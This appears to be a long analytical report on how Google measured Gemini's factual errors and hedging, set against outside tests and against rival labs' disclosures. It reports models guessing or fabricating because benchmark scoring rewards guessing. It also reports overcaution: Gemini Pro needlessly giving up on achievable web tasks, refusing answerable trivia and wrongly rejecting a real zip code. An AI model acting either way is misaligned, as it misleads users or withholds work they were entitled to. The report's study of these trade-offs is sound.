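The captions in both texts mention 95% confidence intervals, but neither table has one for hedging, and Google didn't publish the number of prompts. The December table gives the score as 69.30%. If each prompt counted once, the test must have had at least 114 prompts, because no smaller number can produce that percentage. The margin of error would be about 8.5 points in either direction with 114 prompts and about 3 points with 1,000, so chance can't explain the improvement in either case.

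The baseline's score of 0% suggests that the test contained, or at least counted, only unanswerable prompts. If half of the prompts had been answerable and answering them had counted as correct, a model that never hedged could have scored up to 50%. A test that counts only unanswerable prompts can't detect needless hedging, since a model that replied "I cannot tell" to everything would score 100%.

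It's also a little surprising that the baseline never hedged correctly, because it was already an instruction-tuned assistant and could be expected to recognize a false premise now and then. Google called its tests "challenge sets", so it may have chosen prompts that earlier versions had failed. Or the automatic system may have accepted only certain wordings that only the tuned model had learned. In either case, the increase from 0% to 69.3% would overstate how much Pro improved on unanswerable questions in general.

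### How much needless hedging could matter

Suppose that users send the tuned model 1,000 prompts, of which 200 are unanswerable. At Google's rate it hedges on about 139 of those and makes something up for the other 61. The rest depends on how it handles the 800 answerable prompts, which Google didn't report:

| | Hedges on 2% of answerable prompts | Hedges on 10% of answerable prompts |
|---|---|---|
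| Correct hedges | 139 | 139 |
| Needless hedges | 16 | 80 |
| Share of hedges that are correct | 90% | 63% |

Both versions would score 69.3% on Google's test, but users would find the second much more annoying because more than a third of the questions it labeled unanswerable would have answers.

In general, the share of hedges that are correct is

h · u / [h · u + f · (1 − u)],

where u is the share of prompts that are unanswerable, h is how often the model hedges on them, and f is how often it hedges on the rest. Real users probably ask fewer unanswerable questions than in this example. If only 50 of the 1,000 prompts were unanswerable, the share of correct hedges would fall to about 65% for the first version and 27% for the second.

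Researchers call h the recall, and the share of hedges that are correct the precision. Kirichenko and colleagues measured both and found that precision was generally high in the models they tested, so needless hedging may not have been a serious problem for Gemini Pro either. But a model trained on many examples of hedging is more likely to hedge needlessly than an ordinary assistant, so Google should have reported both numbers.

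### Why models guess

Training a model to hedge means working against incentives to guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, traced one such incentive to the way developers score their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right scores p points on average by guessing and none by declining, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero, as it is for a student taking a multiple-choice exam with no deduction for mistakes.

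The researchers examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades each response on a scale from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may well score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

A deduction for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs c points, guessing earns p − c · (1 − p) on average, and this is above zero only when

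p > c / (1 + c).

With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only if it's more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. (Kalai and colleagues pair the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but their own formula gives 3.)

Even a small penalty for wrong answers can change which model scores higher. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the version of PaLM 2 that always answered scores 6.7 points higher than the version trained to say "I don't know" if wrong answers carry no penalty. With a penalty of a fifth of a point per wrong answer, the cautious version scores slightly higher, and with a penalty of one point it scores 13.9 to the other's −14.0.

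Google had a clear incentive of this kind when it launched Gemini. It advertised Ultra as the first model to beat human experts on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with a score of 90.04% against the experts' 89.8%. If Ultra had declined to answer 1% of the questions, each with a one-in-four chance of a correct guess, it would have lost about 0.25 points and scored slightly below the experts.

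Google's own factuality tests had the opposite flaw, because they rewarded models for not answering. The closed-book test counted only inaccurate responses, and the hedging test apparently counted only responses to unanswerable prompts, so a model that never answered anything would have gotten a perfect score on both. Pro's behavior depended partly on how much weight the team gave these tests relative to the ones that rewarded guessing.

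Human raters can add to the incentive to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the reward model learns this preference. RLHF may also make a model's own probabilities less reliable. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right.

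### Objections to blaming the benchmarks

Scoring can be the main cause of hallucination in assistants even if pre-trained models inevitably hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues proved that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect a pre-trained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. But an assistant can decline to answer. A program that looks up questions in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it can answer only the questions in that database.

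Kalai and colleagues doubt that using existing hallucination tests more often would be enough. A cautious model may do well on a few such tests, but on the many benchmarks used in leaderboards it will still score below one that guesses when unsure. They would rather add a confidence threshold to the instructions of the main benchmarks, such as "answer only if you are more than 75% confident." A single model could then do well at every threshold by adjusting its caution to match.

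Even with search, the model sometimes finds nothing useful and must still either guess or decline to answer. The researchers concede that their three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude. A date that is off by a day counts the same as one that is off by a century, and an essay with one mistake counts the same as one that is entirely invented.

The mathematical argument also leaves open how strongly developers' interest in scores shapes their models, since it shows only that guessing raises scores. Claude Opus 4 declined nearly two-thirds of the questions on SimpleQA Verified, even though Anthropic's models compete on many of the same leaderboards as other developers' models. Developers can evidently resist the incentive to guess, and benchmark scoring is probably one of several causes of guessing.

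### How different kinds of training affect hedging

AbstentionBench offers more direct evidence on how training affects hedging. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and a small language model judges whether each response abstains, meaning that it declines to give a definite answer. The judge matched human labels on about 88% of a sample.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, a successor to Gemini 1.0. It ranked fairly high, but its average was close to that of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, which did about as well as the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Larger models usually know more facts, so recognizing a question with no answer seems to be a somewhat separate skill from knowing facts. Results also varied between datasets, from nearly perfect on a set of questions with unknown answers to almost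 zero on medical cases with missing details.

To see which training stage matters, the researchers tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a version after each stage. They compared each version with the pre-trained Llama model it was built on. SFT and DPO mostly improved abstention, but on questions with missing context, post-training made it worse, with a sharp drop during SFT. The researchers suspect that the SFT data contained too few such questions. These questions resemble one of the two kinds Google named, so the result may help explain why Gemini Pro did so badly before it received targeted examples. It also suggests that general tuning would not have solved the problem.

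Tülu's last stage was reinforcement learning on math problems and other tasks with checkable answers, and it reduced abstention. This stage created the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe. If a model guesses right one time in ten and earns a point for each correct answer, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so training makes guessing more common. Deducting a point for each wrong answer would lower the average for guessing to −0.8, and training would then make "I don't know" more common. This only works if the model can distinguish the questions it is likely to get wrong. Otherwise it may learn to decline too often or too rarely on all kinds of questions.

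Training models to reason at length before answering can have a similar effect. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants that their developers had started from:

| Reasoning model | Starting model |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| s1.1 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B |

Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even on math and science questions, where reasoning training is supposed to help most. The researchers then varied the length of s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Longer reasoning produced more correct answers to answerable questions, but abstention stayed the same on one dataset and got worse on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed, so this may not hold for every reasoning model.

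The models often expressed doubts while reasoning but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concluded that reasoning models can recognize internally that a problem has no solution but fail to state this in their answers. If so, better training for the final response might help a good deal.

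An easier remedy is to describe the kinds of unanswerable question in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. This made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, with no significant loss of precision. Kirichenko and colleagues consider it useful in practice but doubt that it improves the models' underlying ability to reason about uncertainty.

### What current Gemini models do when they don't know

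Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer, and a model should decline only when it doesn't know that answer. Google's definition of hedging covers this case least clearly. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a language model generated the original questions from academic and industry sources. The benchmark doesn't test false premises or supplied texts, so its results aren't a follow-up to Gemini 1.0's 69.3% result.

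Its main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct one adds, so a model should answer only if it's more than 50% likely to be right. Unlike Google's hedging test, this score also penalizes too much caution, since a model that declines every question gets 0. Only four of the first 40 models tested scored above 0, The Decoder reported, so the other 36 would have done at least as well by declining every question.

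When Gemini 3 Flash didn't have the right answer, it nearly always gave a wrong one. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis found a very different pattern in Gemini 4 Argon, which gave a wrong answer in only 15% of such cases. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the rate was 51%. Converted to shares of all questions, the results look like this:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Score |
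|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | about 7.5% | about 42.5% | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | about 19% | about 18% | 43 |

The two models were practically tied, but with different mixes of right and wrong answers. Astra gave 13 more correct answers per 100 questions, so someone who can easily check answers would probably prefer it. If each wrong answer lost three points, as it might for someone who has no time to check, Argon would win by about 27 to 6.

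Argon's caution may have lowered its share of correct answers, which was 5 points below that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an earlier Google model. Argon may instead have stored fewer facts. The benchmark results can't show which explanation is right, because the benchmark doesn't test what a model would have said if forced to answer.

Artificial Analysis revised the benchmark in October 2026 and removed questions that had become too easy. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists hallucination rates of 4% for Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Voss's article gave a rate of 4.2% for Carbon, so Voss probably confused the two models. Removing easy questions explains little of Argon's drop from 15% to 4%, because the rate leaves out correct answers. Google may have updated the model, or the testers may have changed their prompts or grading.

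Carbon has the highest overall score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48. Its score and hallucination rate together imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and declined or only partly answered the other 37% or so. It therefore seems to combine broad knowledge with a tendency to decline questions it can't answer, at least on short factual questions. When Artificial Analysis published its first results for Carbon in late October, Google was still offering the model only to selected users.

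## Do outside tests and reporting bear out Google's figures?

Nobody outside Google can repeat its factuality tests, because the prompts are private and the company never released the version of Gemini Pro that lacked the factuality training. Outsiders could only test the finished model on their own questions. Those tests can show whether the model behaved as its scores suggest, but they can't confirm the improvement Google reported on any of the three behaviors. There is some outside support for the hedging result and a little, mostly indirect, for the attribution result. There is none for the low rate of factual errors, at least as a general description of the model.

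There is a decent reason to keep test prompts private: tests published on the web tend to end up in training data, and a model may then score well by memorizing them. To avoid this, *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) generates new questions for each evaluation and is designed to keep scores stable from one set of questions to the next. Google could have published a similar method for generating questions without revealing any of its prompts.

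### Knowledge questions

The first detailed outside comparison came within weeks of the launch. In *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities*, Akter, Yu and colleagues (2023) sent the same prompts to Gemini Pro, two OpenAI models and Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. Most of the researchers were at Carnegie Mellon University. They ran the tests between 11 and 22 December 2023 and used Gemini through Vertex AI, so they tested the developer model and not Bard.

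Their main test of knowledge was MMLU, with 14,042 multiple-choice questions. A second group, Taveekitworachai, Abdullah and Thawonmas (2024), in *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners*, used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, which has no answer options, as the baseline for an experiment on hallucination. Both groups found Gemini Pro somewhat behind GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model it was supposed to match or beat:

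| Share correct | Gemini Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, answering directly | 65.2% | 67.8% | 80.5% |
| MMLU, reasoning step by step | 62.1% | 70.1% | 79.0% |
| TriviaQA | 70.2% | 81.0% | 85.4% |

Google disagreed with this ranking, and a spokesperson said Gemini Pro had performed better than GPT-3.5 in the company's own research, according to a VentureBeat article reposted on AIPressRoom. Both sides could be right about their own tests, since Akter and colleagues found that scores depended on how the prompts were worded. They also consulted the Gemini team and adopted some of its recommended prompts where these helped every model.

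MMLU is also an imperfect test of memory. Gemini Pro chose option D far more often than the other models. Akter and colleagues suggest this may mean that Google hadn't tuned it much for multiple-choice questions. A model with this bias will get some questions wrong even though it has learned the answer.

On TriviaQA, Gemini Pro failed to give the expected answer about 30% of the time. Safety filters blocked roughly 6% of the responses, so at most 24% were wrong answers or admissions of ignorance. That is still about seven times the 3.4% error rate in the December text. The gap again suggests that Google's prompts were fairly easy.

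The filters also matter because a blocked response can't contain an error. When Akter and colleagues turned the adjustable filters on, Gemini Pro responded to more than 95% of the questions in most MMLU subjects, but only 85% on moral scenarios and 28% on human sexuality. Even with these filters off, it blocked most translations into 12 of 20 languages, including Tamil, Irish and Hausa. It translated well into the other eight and beat both OpenAI models in five of them. Google didn't report how its factuality test counted blocked responses.

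### Questions from voters

The worst result for Gemini Pro came from a test with local facts. On 25 January 2024, more than 40 election officials and other experts met in New York to rate answers to questions that a voter might ask. They judged most of Gemini's answers inaccurate, as reported in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*:

| | Gemini Pro | GPT-4 | All five models |
|---|---|---|---|
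| Inaccurate | over 60% | 19% | 51% |
| Incomplete | 62% | not given | 38% |

The test used the model's API version of 13 December 2023, which makes the results unusually relevant to Google's figures. The questions weren't trick questions. The organizers took many of them from election offices' FAQ pages, according to Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries*.

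But the test had only 26 questions, so chance alone could move Gemini's score by nearly 20 points in either direction. The experts could also see which model had written each answer. The grading was strict, too, since a long answer with one wrong phone number counted as inaccurate. These limitations do not fully explain the gap between Gemini's score and 3.4%.

Seven of the questions asked where to vote in a particular zip code, and Gemini got six of them wrong. For a Phoenix zip code, it listed outdated polling places, many of them outside the area. An outdated answer like this would send a voter to the wrong place, but by Bang and colleagues' definition it isn't a hallucination if it agrees with the training data.

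Another answer resembled a hedge. When asked where to vote in 19121, a zip code in North Philadelphia, Gemini replied that no U.S. voting precinct had that code. A model that has learned to correct false premises can also wrongly reject a true one. The experts unanimously rated this answer harmful.

Google objected that the test had used the API through a third-party service and not the consumer app. The objection is fair for the app, where Google had promised to restrict election questions, but it is no defense of the factuality figures, because the revised *Gemini* attributes those to API Pro.

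### Noticing that something is missing

The best outside evidence for the hedging training comes from an experiment by Taveekitworachai and colleagues. They told each model to answer a question using the examples in an "Examples" section, but left that section out of the prompt. Gemini Pro often objected, typically by replying that it couldn't answer because the context didn't contain the information. GPT-4 Turbo also objected at times, but the other models in the experiment did not.

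| Type of question | Gemini Pro objected | GPT-4 Turbo objected | Gemini Pro's accuracy without and with the false instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 64.7% | 7.9% | 70.2%, 25.3% |
| Yes-or-no questions that need reasoning (StrategyQA) | 26.3% | 53.9% | 67.0%, 50.7% |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 1.3% | 0.1% | 51.6%, 66.5% |
| High-school reading comprehension (RACE) | 0.2% | 0.1% | 77.8%, 79.5% |

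Taveekitworachai and colleagues connect the result on trivia to the training that Google had described in its report. That is plausible. Gemini Pro objected to a missing source in 647 of 1,000 cases, and Google had trained it to say when a source lacked the answer. (That 64.7% is close to Google's 69.3% is a coincidence, since the two tests have little in common.)

But the accuracy column shows a problem that Google's test couldn't detect. Gemini Pro could answer most of the trivia questions when the prompt didn't mention examples, but one confusing sentence made it lose about 450 correct answers per 1,000 questions. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on trivia fell by less than a point. A better response would have pointed out the missing section and then answered anyway, as GPT-4 Turbo did in several published responses.

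Putting the instruction at the end of the prompt and adding "step-by-step" hurt Gemini Pro's accuracy even more. The model scored 0.9% on trivia, compared with 61.6% when given an ordinary request to think step by step.

The behavior also didn't appear with every kind of prompt. In reading comprehension, where the prompt did include a text, Gemini Pro's answers almost never mentioned that the examples were missing. In math, its accuracy rose. Taveekitworachai and colleagues take such gains as a sign that a model is hallucinating useful examples, but the instruction may instead have led it to write out more of its working.

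### Giving up too easily

Another part of Akter and colleagues' study, unrelated to factuality, provides more evidence of needless hedging. They had the models carry out tasks on simulated websites, such as finding an order in an online shop, and told them to stop if a task seemed impossible. Gemini Pro labeled 80.6% of the tasks impossible and GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled 47.7%, though only 4.4% actually were.

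One can estimate how well each model told the two kinds of task apart. Gemini Pro succeeded on 7.12% of all tasks but on only 3.52% of the achievable ones. If success on an impossible task means declaring it impossible, its success rate x on those tasks follows from

7.12 = 0.956 · 3.52 + 0.044 · x,

which gives an x of about 85%. The other impossibility verdicts must then have fallen on achievable tasks, about 80% of which it wrongly gave up on. So Gemini Pro was hardly more likely to give up on an impossible task than on a possible one. The same calculation for GPT-3.5 Turbo gives about 62% and 47%, which is poor but at least shows some discrimination.

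Navigating websites is very different from answering a question about meeting notes, and a model that is bad at a task may call it impossible for that reason alone. The result therefore doesn't show that Gemini Pro hedged on 80% of answerable questions. It does show that a model can score high on impossible cases with almost no ability to tell them from possible ones, and Google published scores only for impossible cases.

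### Medical questions

Pal and Sankarasubbu (2024), in *Gemini Goes to Med School*, tested the Gemini Pro API with a benchmark called *Med-HALT* (2023), which draws on medical exams from Spain, India, the United States and Taiwan. It contains nonsensical questions that a model should recognize as fake, as well as tests of overconfidence and recall:

| Test | Correct |
|---|---|
| Recognizing fake medical questions | 82.6% |
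| Judging whether a suggested answer is right | 36.2% |
| Choosing "none of the above" when no listed answer is right | 23.3% |
| Giving the web link for an article from its title | 39.7% |
| Giving an article's title from its database number | 0.7% |

The first row supports Google's claim about false premises. The third row weakens it. A question whose listed answers are all wrong also rests on a false premise, and Gemini Pro usually picked one of those answers. The model may have learned to spot absurd questions but not to doubt questions that look sensible.

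Pal and Sankarasubbu conclude that Gemini is highly susceptible to hallucination and overconfidence, but some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They call a score of 2 on the test with suggested answers a warning sign. That score is probably a typing error, because their formula gives a point for each correct answer and deducts a quarter point for each wrong one, so 36.2% correct would score about 20.

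The 0.7% for article titles is also hard to interpret. Almost no one could recall a title from a database number, and the right response is to admit not knowing. The scoring formula counts answers only as correct or incorrect, so the published score doesn't show how often Gemini Pro invented a title rather than admitting that it didn't know.

### Questions the model can't answer reliably

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) is more informative on this point. The three researchers, all at Google Research and one also at Tel Aviv University, tested all three sizes of Gemini and two OpenAI models on factual questions.

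They asked each question once, then 20 more times, and measured the model's confidence as the share of the later answers that didn't contradict the first. They also scored how decisive the first answer sounded, from 0 to 1. For a response with a single claim, faithfulness is

1 − |decisiveness − confidence|.

If 8 of the 20 later answers contradict the first, confidence is 0.6. An unhedged answer, with a decisiveness of 1, then scores 0.6, while "I think it was 1961, but I'm not sure" might have a decisiveness of 0.6 and score a perfect 1. The researchers gave every confidence level equal weight when averaging the scores, so a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5.

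With ordinary prompts, Gemini Pro scored 0.53 and 0.54 on the two sets of questions, and Ultra scored 0.54 on both. None of the models expressed any uncertainty, and on average they declined only about 1% of the questions. The prompt asked for a single succinct sentence, which may have discouraged caveats. But even when told explicitly to express its uncertainty, Pro reached only 0.57. Ultra did better with that instruction, scoring 0.70 on one set and 0.59 on the other.

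Google's closed-book test left open whether the error rate fell because Pro had learned to decline. If Pro declined as rarely on Google's prompts as it did here, declining can explain only a small part of the improvement.

Together, the study and the experiment on missing examples suggest that the hedging training had an uneven effect. Gemini Pro often objected when a prompt referred to missing material, but it rarely admitted that its own knowledge was shaky. That fits Google's definition of hedging, which is least clear about facts the model never learned.

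### Answers from a supplied text

None of these studies measured attribution. The closest tests were reading comprehension, where Gemini Pro answered 77.8% of the high-school questions correctly, and yes, no or maybe questions about medical abstracts, where its best score was 70.7%. A multiple-choice answer can't contain an invented detail, so these scores are weak evidence of whether an email based on a transcript would be faithful to it.

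Summaries are a better comparison. The AI company Vectara had models summarize short news articles and used a program to check the summaries for invented information. Proof News cites Vectara's finding that the rate ranged from about 3% for GPT-4 to 27% for Google's earlier PaLM chat model. Vectara later added Gemini Pro to its public leaderboard, at roughly 5%.

Vectara's result agrees with Google's claim that attribution improved, but the baseline is a different model, and new pre-training could explain the whole gain. The result doesn't confirm Google's 60% score, since it implies that about 95% of the summaries were faithful. That figure is probably higher because short articles are much easier to stay faithful to than whatever Google used.

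### The Oscars complaint

Ordinary users began testing Bard as soon as Google added Gemini Pro to it. VentureBeat reported that one of them, Victor de Lucca, posted a conversation in which Bard failed to list the 2023 Oscar winners correctly. Bard named Brendan Gleeson as best actor, according to WinBuzzer (2023), though Brendan Fraser had won.

Such posts can't refute a measured error rate, because people share a chatbot's mistakes far more often than its correct answers, and nobody knows how many questions the complainers had asked. If a chatbot gives a million factual answers a day and 3.4% are wrong, it produces 34,000 wrong answers daily, enough for many news stories even if the reported rate is accurate. Google also measured its rate without search, on a different model from the one in Bard.

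The Oscars mistake is still informative because the question was so easy. The awards had taken place nine months earlier, and the press had widely reported the winners. De Lucca complained that a chatbot able to look things up should no longer fail on such questions. Bard's access to Google Search hadn't prevented the error, whether it misread the results or didn't search at all.

### Who rated the responses?

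Google didn't say who the annotators behind its closed-book and attribution figures were, how long they had, or how often they agreed. The launch of Gemini Advanced had the same problem. Google said that its "third-party raters" preferred it in blind evaluations, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Good Is Google Gemini Advanced?* pointed out the lack of transparency.

These details can change the result. Suppose annotators caught 70% of the errors before the factuality training but only 50% afterward, because the remaining errors were subtler. The true error rates would then be 11.3% and 6.8%, rather than the 7.9% and 3.4% in the December text, and the reduction would be 40% instead of 57%. Conversely, if annotators wrongly marked 1% of the correct responses as inaccurate, those mistakes would account for almost a third of the 3.4%.

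The election test gives an idea of how much raters can disagree. Majorities of the expert teams rated 51% of the answers inaccurate, but 63% drew an objection from at least one expert. The work was also slow. No team got through more than 25 answers in the day, and at that pace the roughly 3,000 responses in one half of Google's December test would have taken a team 120 days. Google's prompts probably led to shorter answers that were easier to check, but its annotators must have worked much faster or in much larger numbers.

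Journalists have reported on the contract workers who rate answers for Google, though not on these particular annotators. In July 2023, when Bard ran on PaLM 2, Bloomberg described raters of Bard's answers who worked for outside firms and sometimes had as little as three minutes per task. Google replied that it also had other ways of improving accuracy. TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that contractors rating Gemini could no longer skip a prompt just because they lacked the specialist knowledge to judge it. In September 2025, when Gemini 1.0 was long out of date, The Guardian quoted raters of Google's AI products whose time limits had shrunk.

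Google replied to the two later reports that ratings help it measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its algorithms. This is hard to reconcile with Google's own account of Gemini 1.0, in which human preferences trained the reward model, unless different people supplied those preferences or Google means "directly" very narrowly.

The reporting therefore can't show that the annotators behind the 3.4% were rushed or unqualified. It does give reason to ask about their working conditions, since a rater with three minutes and no background in the subject tends to miss the plausible errors that factuality training is supposed to remove. Google could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how long annotators spent on each response and how often they agreed, as Rashkin and colleagues did when they introduced AIS.

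## How did the disclosure compare with OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's?

Of the four companies, Meta published the most about how it tuned its model, and OpenAI gave the most detail about the data it used to train against hallucination. Only Anthropic reported how often a model answered correctly, answered wrongly and said it didn't know. Google's main contribution was a before-and-after test of its factuality training that scored each of the three behaviors separately, and none of the other companies published anything quite like it.

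The rivals' main documents from that period are:

- OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023), which includes a "system card" on the model's risks and safeguards.
- Meta's *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, July 2023), about a family of models that Meta let people download.
- Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 (July 2023), its announcement of Claude 2.1 (November 2023) and its model card for Claude 3 (March 2024).

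The table compares them with the two versions of Google's report. The last three rows concern tests of the tuned models' factual accuracy.

| | Google, December text | Google, revised text | OpenAI, GPT-4 | Anthropic, Claude 2 to 3 | Meta, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training stages named | Partly given | Given | Given | Given | Given |
| Algorithm named | Absent | Absent | Given | Absent | Given |
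| Amounts of tuning data | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Given |
| Reward design | Partly given | Partly given | Partly given | Partly given | Given |
| Instructions to raters | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly given |
| Factuality test results | Given | Given | Given | Given | Partly given |
| Abstention measured | Partly given | Partly given | Absent | Given | Absent |
| Test sets released | Absent | Absent | Partly given | Partly given | Given |

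"Partly given" covers a wide range of disclosures. Google gets this rating twice for reward design, once because the December text includes the heads and the weighted sum, and once because the revised text includes the kinds of human feedback. Google also gets it for abstention because it scored hedging only on prompts that apparently had no answer.

### Amounts, algorithms and rewards

Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on 27,540 example responses. It trained the reward models on about 1.4 million comparisons from its own raters and another 1.5 million from public datasets. Its raters made roughly 50 comparisons for every example response, which shows that most of the human effort went into comparisons.

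These numbers also give some context for Google's remark in the December text about the quality and quantity of tuning data. Meta stopped collecting example responses at 27,540 because it found that a fairly small, carefully checked set worked well. Google may have reached the same conclusion, but the December text doesn't say whether it used 5,000 examples or 500,000.

In the last stage, Meta used rejection sampling, in which the model writes several responses, the reward model picks the best one, and the model trains to reproduce it. In the final round of that stage, Meta added proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can change the model. OpenAI also named PPO as its method for GPT-4.

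Raters at Meta indicated how much better the preferred response was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". Meta built this into the usual formula for training a reward model by adding a margin m:

L_RM = −log [1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m))].

If the preferred response scores one point higher, the loss without a margin is 0.31. In one of the settings Meta tried, the margin m is 1 when the preferred response is significantly better, which raises the loss to 0.69. The reward model then has to score the preferred response two points higher to bring the loss back to 0.31.

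Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and it published the rule for combining them. If a prompt had been marked as risky, or if the safety score was below 0.15, only the safety score counted. Otherwise, only the helpfulness score counted. A high helpfulness score therefore can't offset a very low safety score, as it can in a weighted sum like Google's.

A rule like this for factuality would have changed the result in the invented example about the composer's visit to Vienna. The confident false date had a factuality score of 0.1, which is below the threshold, so its reward would be 0.1. "I cannot tell" would pass the threshold and receive its helpfulness score of 0.3. The honest response would therefore get the higher reward, without anyone having to choose the right weights. But Meta had no reward model for factuality. It asked the people who wrote its example responses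 to be truthful, and otherwise left facts to the raters' general judgment of helpfulness. Google included factuality in its reward but did not disclose the weights that would show how much it counted.

OpenAI added a rule-based reward model to the usual recipe. GPT-4 itself used a written set of rules to classify responses into categories, such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, or disallowed content. The category then produced an extra reward during reinforcement learning. OpenAI published one complete set of these rules, but not the instructions it gave its human raters. The rules covered refusals, not factual errors.

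### OpenAI's data against hallucination

In its system card, OpenAI divided hallucinations in much the same way as Google, though its terms can be confusing. "Open-domain" hallucinations are false answers from memory, which Google tests with closed-book prompts. "Closed-domain" hallucinations are statements that the supplied text doesn't support.

For answers from memory, OpenAI collected ChatGPT responses that users had flagged as false and gathered additional comparisons to train its reward models. For answers from a supplied text, it had GPT-4 produce the comparisons. With a set of meeting notes, the process would go like this:

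1. GPT-4 writes an email based on the notes.
2. It receives the notes and the email again and lists every hallucination, perhaps a budget figure that isn't in the notes.
3. It rewrites the email without the hallucinations.
4. It checks the new email. If it finds nothing wrong, the two emails become a training pair in which the new one is preferred. If it does find something, it tries again, up to five times.

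The obvious weakness is that GPT-4 checks its own work. If it misreads the notes the same way every time, the error stays in the "corrected" email. Still, another developer could try this method from the description alone and test how often the check fails. Google's single sentence about targeted datasets and RLHF gives too little detail for that. Google may have used a very similar process for attribution, but outsiders can't tell.

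OpenAI gave this much detail despite stating in the document's introduction that the report would contain no further details about the training method, among other things. *OpenAI* (2024), an assessment of GPT-4's documentation by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes this statement. OpenAI evidently considered some of its safety work less sensitive than the rest of its training method.

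### Figures for factual accuracy

All four companies reported that their newer or tuned models were more accurate, but they compared them with different things.

OpenAI used internal tests in nine categories. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding false answers from memory, and 29 points higher at staying faithful to a supplied text. Like Google's comparison of Gemini Pro with PaLM 2, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because the models also differed in pre-training. OpenAI's results on TruthfulQA, a public set of questions about common misconceptions, are better evidence of the effect of tuning. The untuned GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and most of the improvement came with RLHF. The system card reports accuracy of about 60% after the work on hallucinations, compared with about 30% for an earlier version.

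Meta also used TruthfulQA, on which the largest Llama 2 model gave truthful and informative answers to 50.2% of the questions before tuning and 64.1% after. The test is narrow, and Meta did no special training for factuality, so the result is weak evidence about answers from a supplied text or about obscure facts. But Meta released both the pre-trained and the tuned models, and the questions are public, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the comparison or run a better one. Only Google can do this for Gemini, because no one else has the pre-trained model.

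Anthropic's announcement of Claude 2.1 came out 15 days before Gemini. It reported that Claude 2.1 made half as many false statements as Claude 2.0 on a set of difficult factual questions. It distinguished wrong answers from admissions of not knowing, using a question about the fifth most populous city in Bolivia as an example. On long documents, Claude 2.1 gave 30% fewer incorrect answers and was three to four times less likely to conclude wrongly that a document supported a claim. These figures are all relative, and the announcement didn't show whether halving the errors meant going from, say, 40% wrong to 20% or from 4% to 2%.

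The disclosure in the Claude 3 model card is better. Anthropic divided answers into correct, incorrect and unsure, and briefly defined each category. An answer counted as unsure only if the model cited a lack of knowledge, answered no part of the question, and said nothing that contradicted the reference answer. On 100 obscure questions, Claude 3 Opus answered 46.5% correctly, almost twice as many as Claude 2.1. On questions with several parts, correct answers rose from 43.8% to 62.8%, and incorrect answers fell by about half.

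Anthropic's model gave more correct answers and fewer incorrect ones, so the gain can't have come only from declining more often. Google's published numbers don't rule out that explanation for its drop from 7.9% to 3.4%. Anthropic also acknowledged the trade-off between avoiding mistakes and answering as many questions as possible.

Anthropic compared two generations of models, and its model card doesn't explain which part of the training made Claude 3 more accurate. Google's design was better on this point because it changed the tuning and, as far as one can tell, kept the model the same. An ideal disclosure would have compared two versions of one model, as Google did, and sorted the answers into three kinds, as Anthropic did.

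OpenAI also published figures showing that tuning made GPT-4 less well calibrated. On part of MMLU, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.007 before tuning to 0.074 after. Google didn't report side effects of the factuality training, not even how many answerable questions Gemini Pro needlessly hedged on.

### The Stanford index

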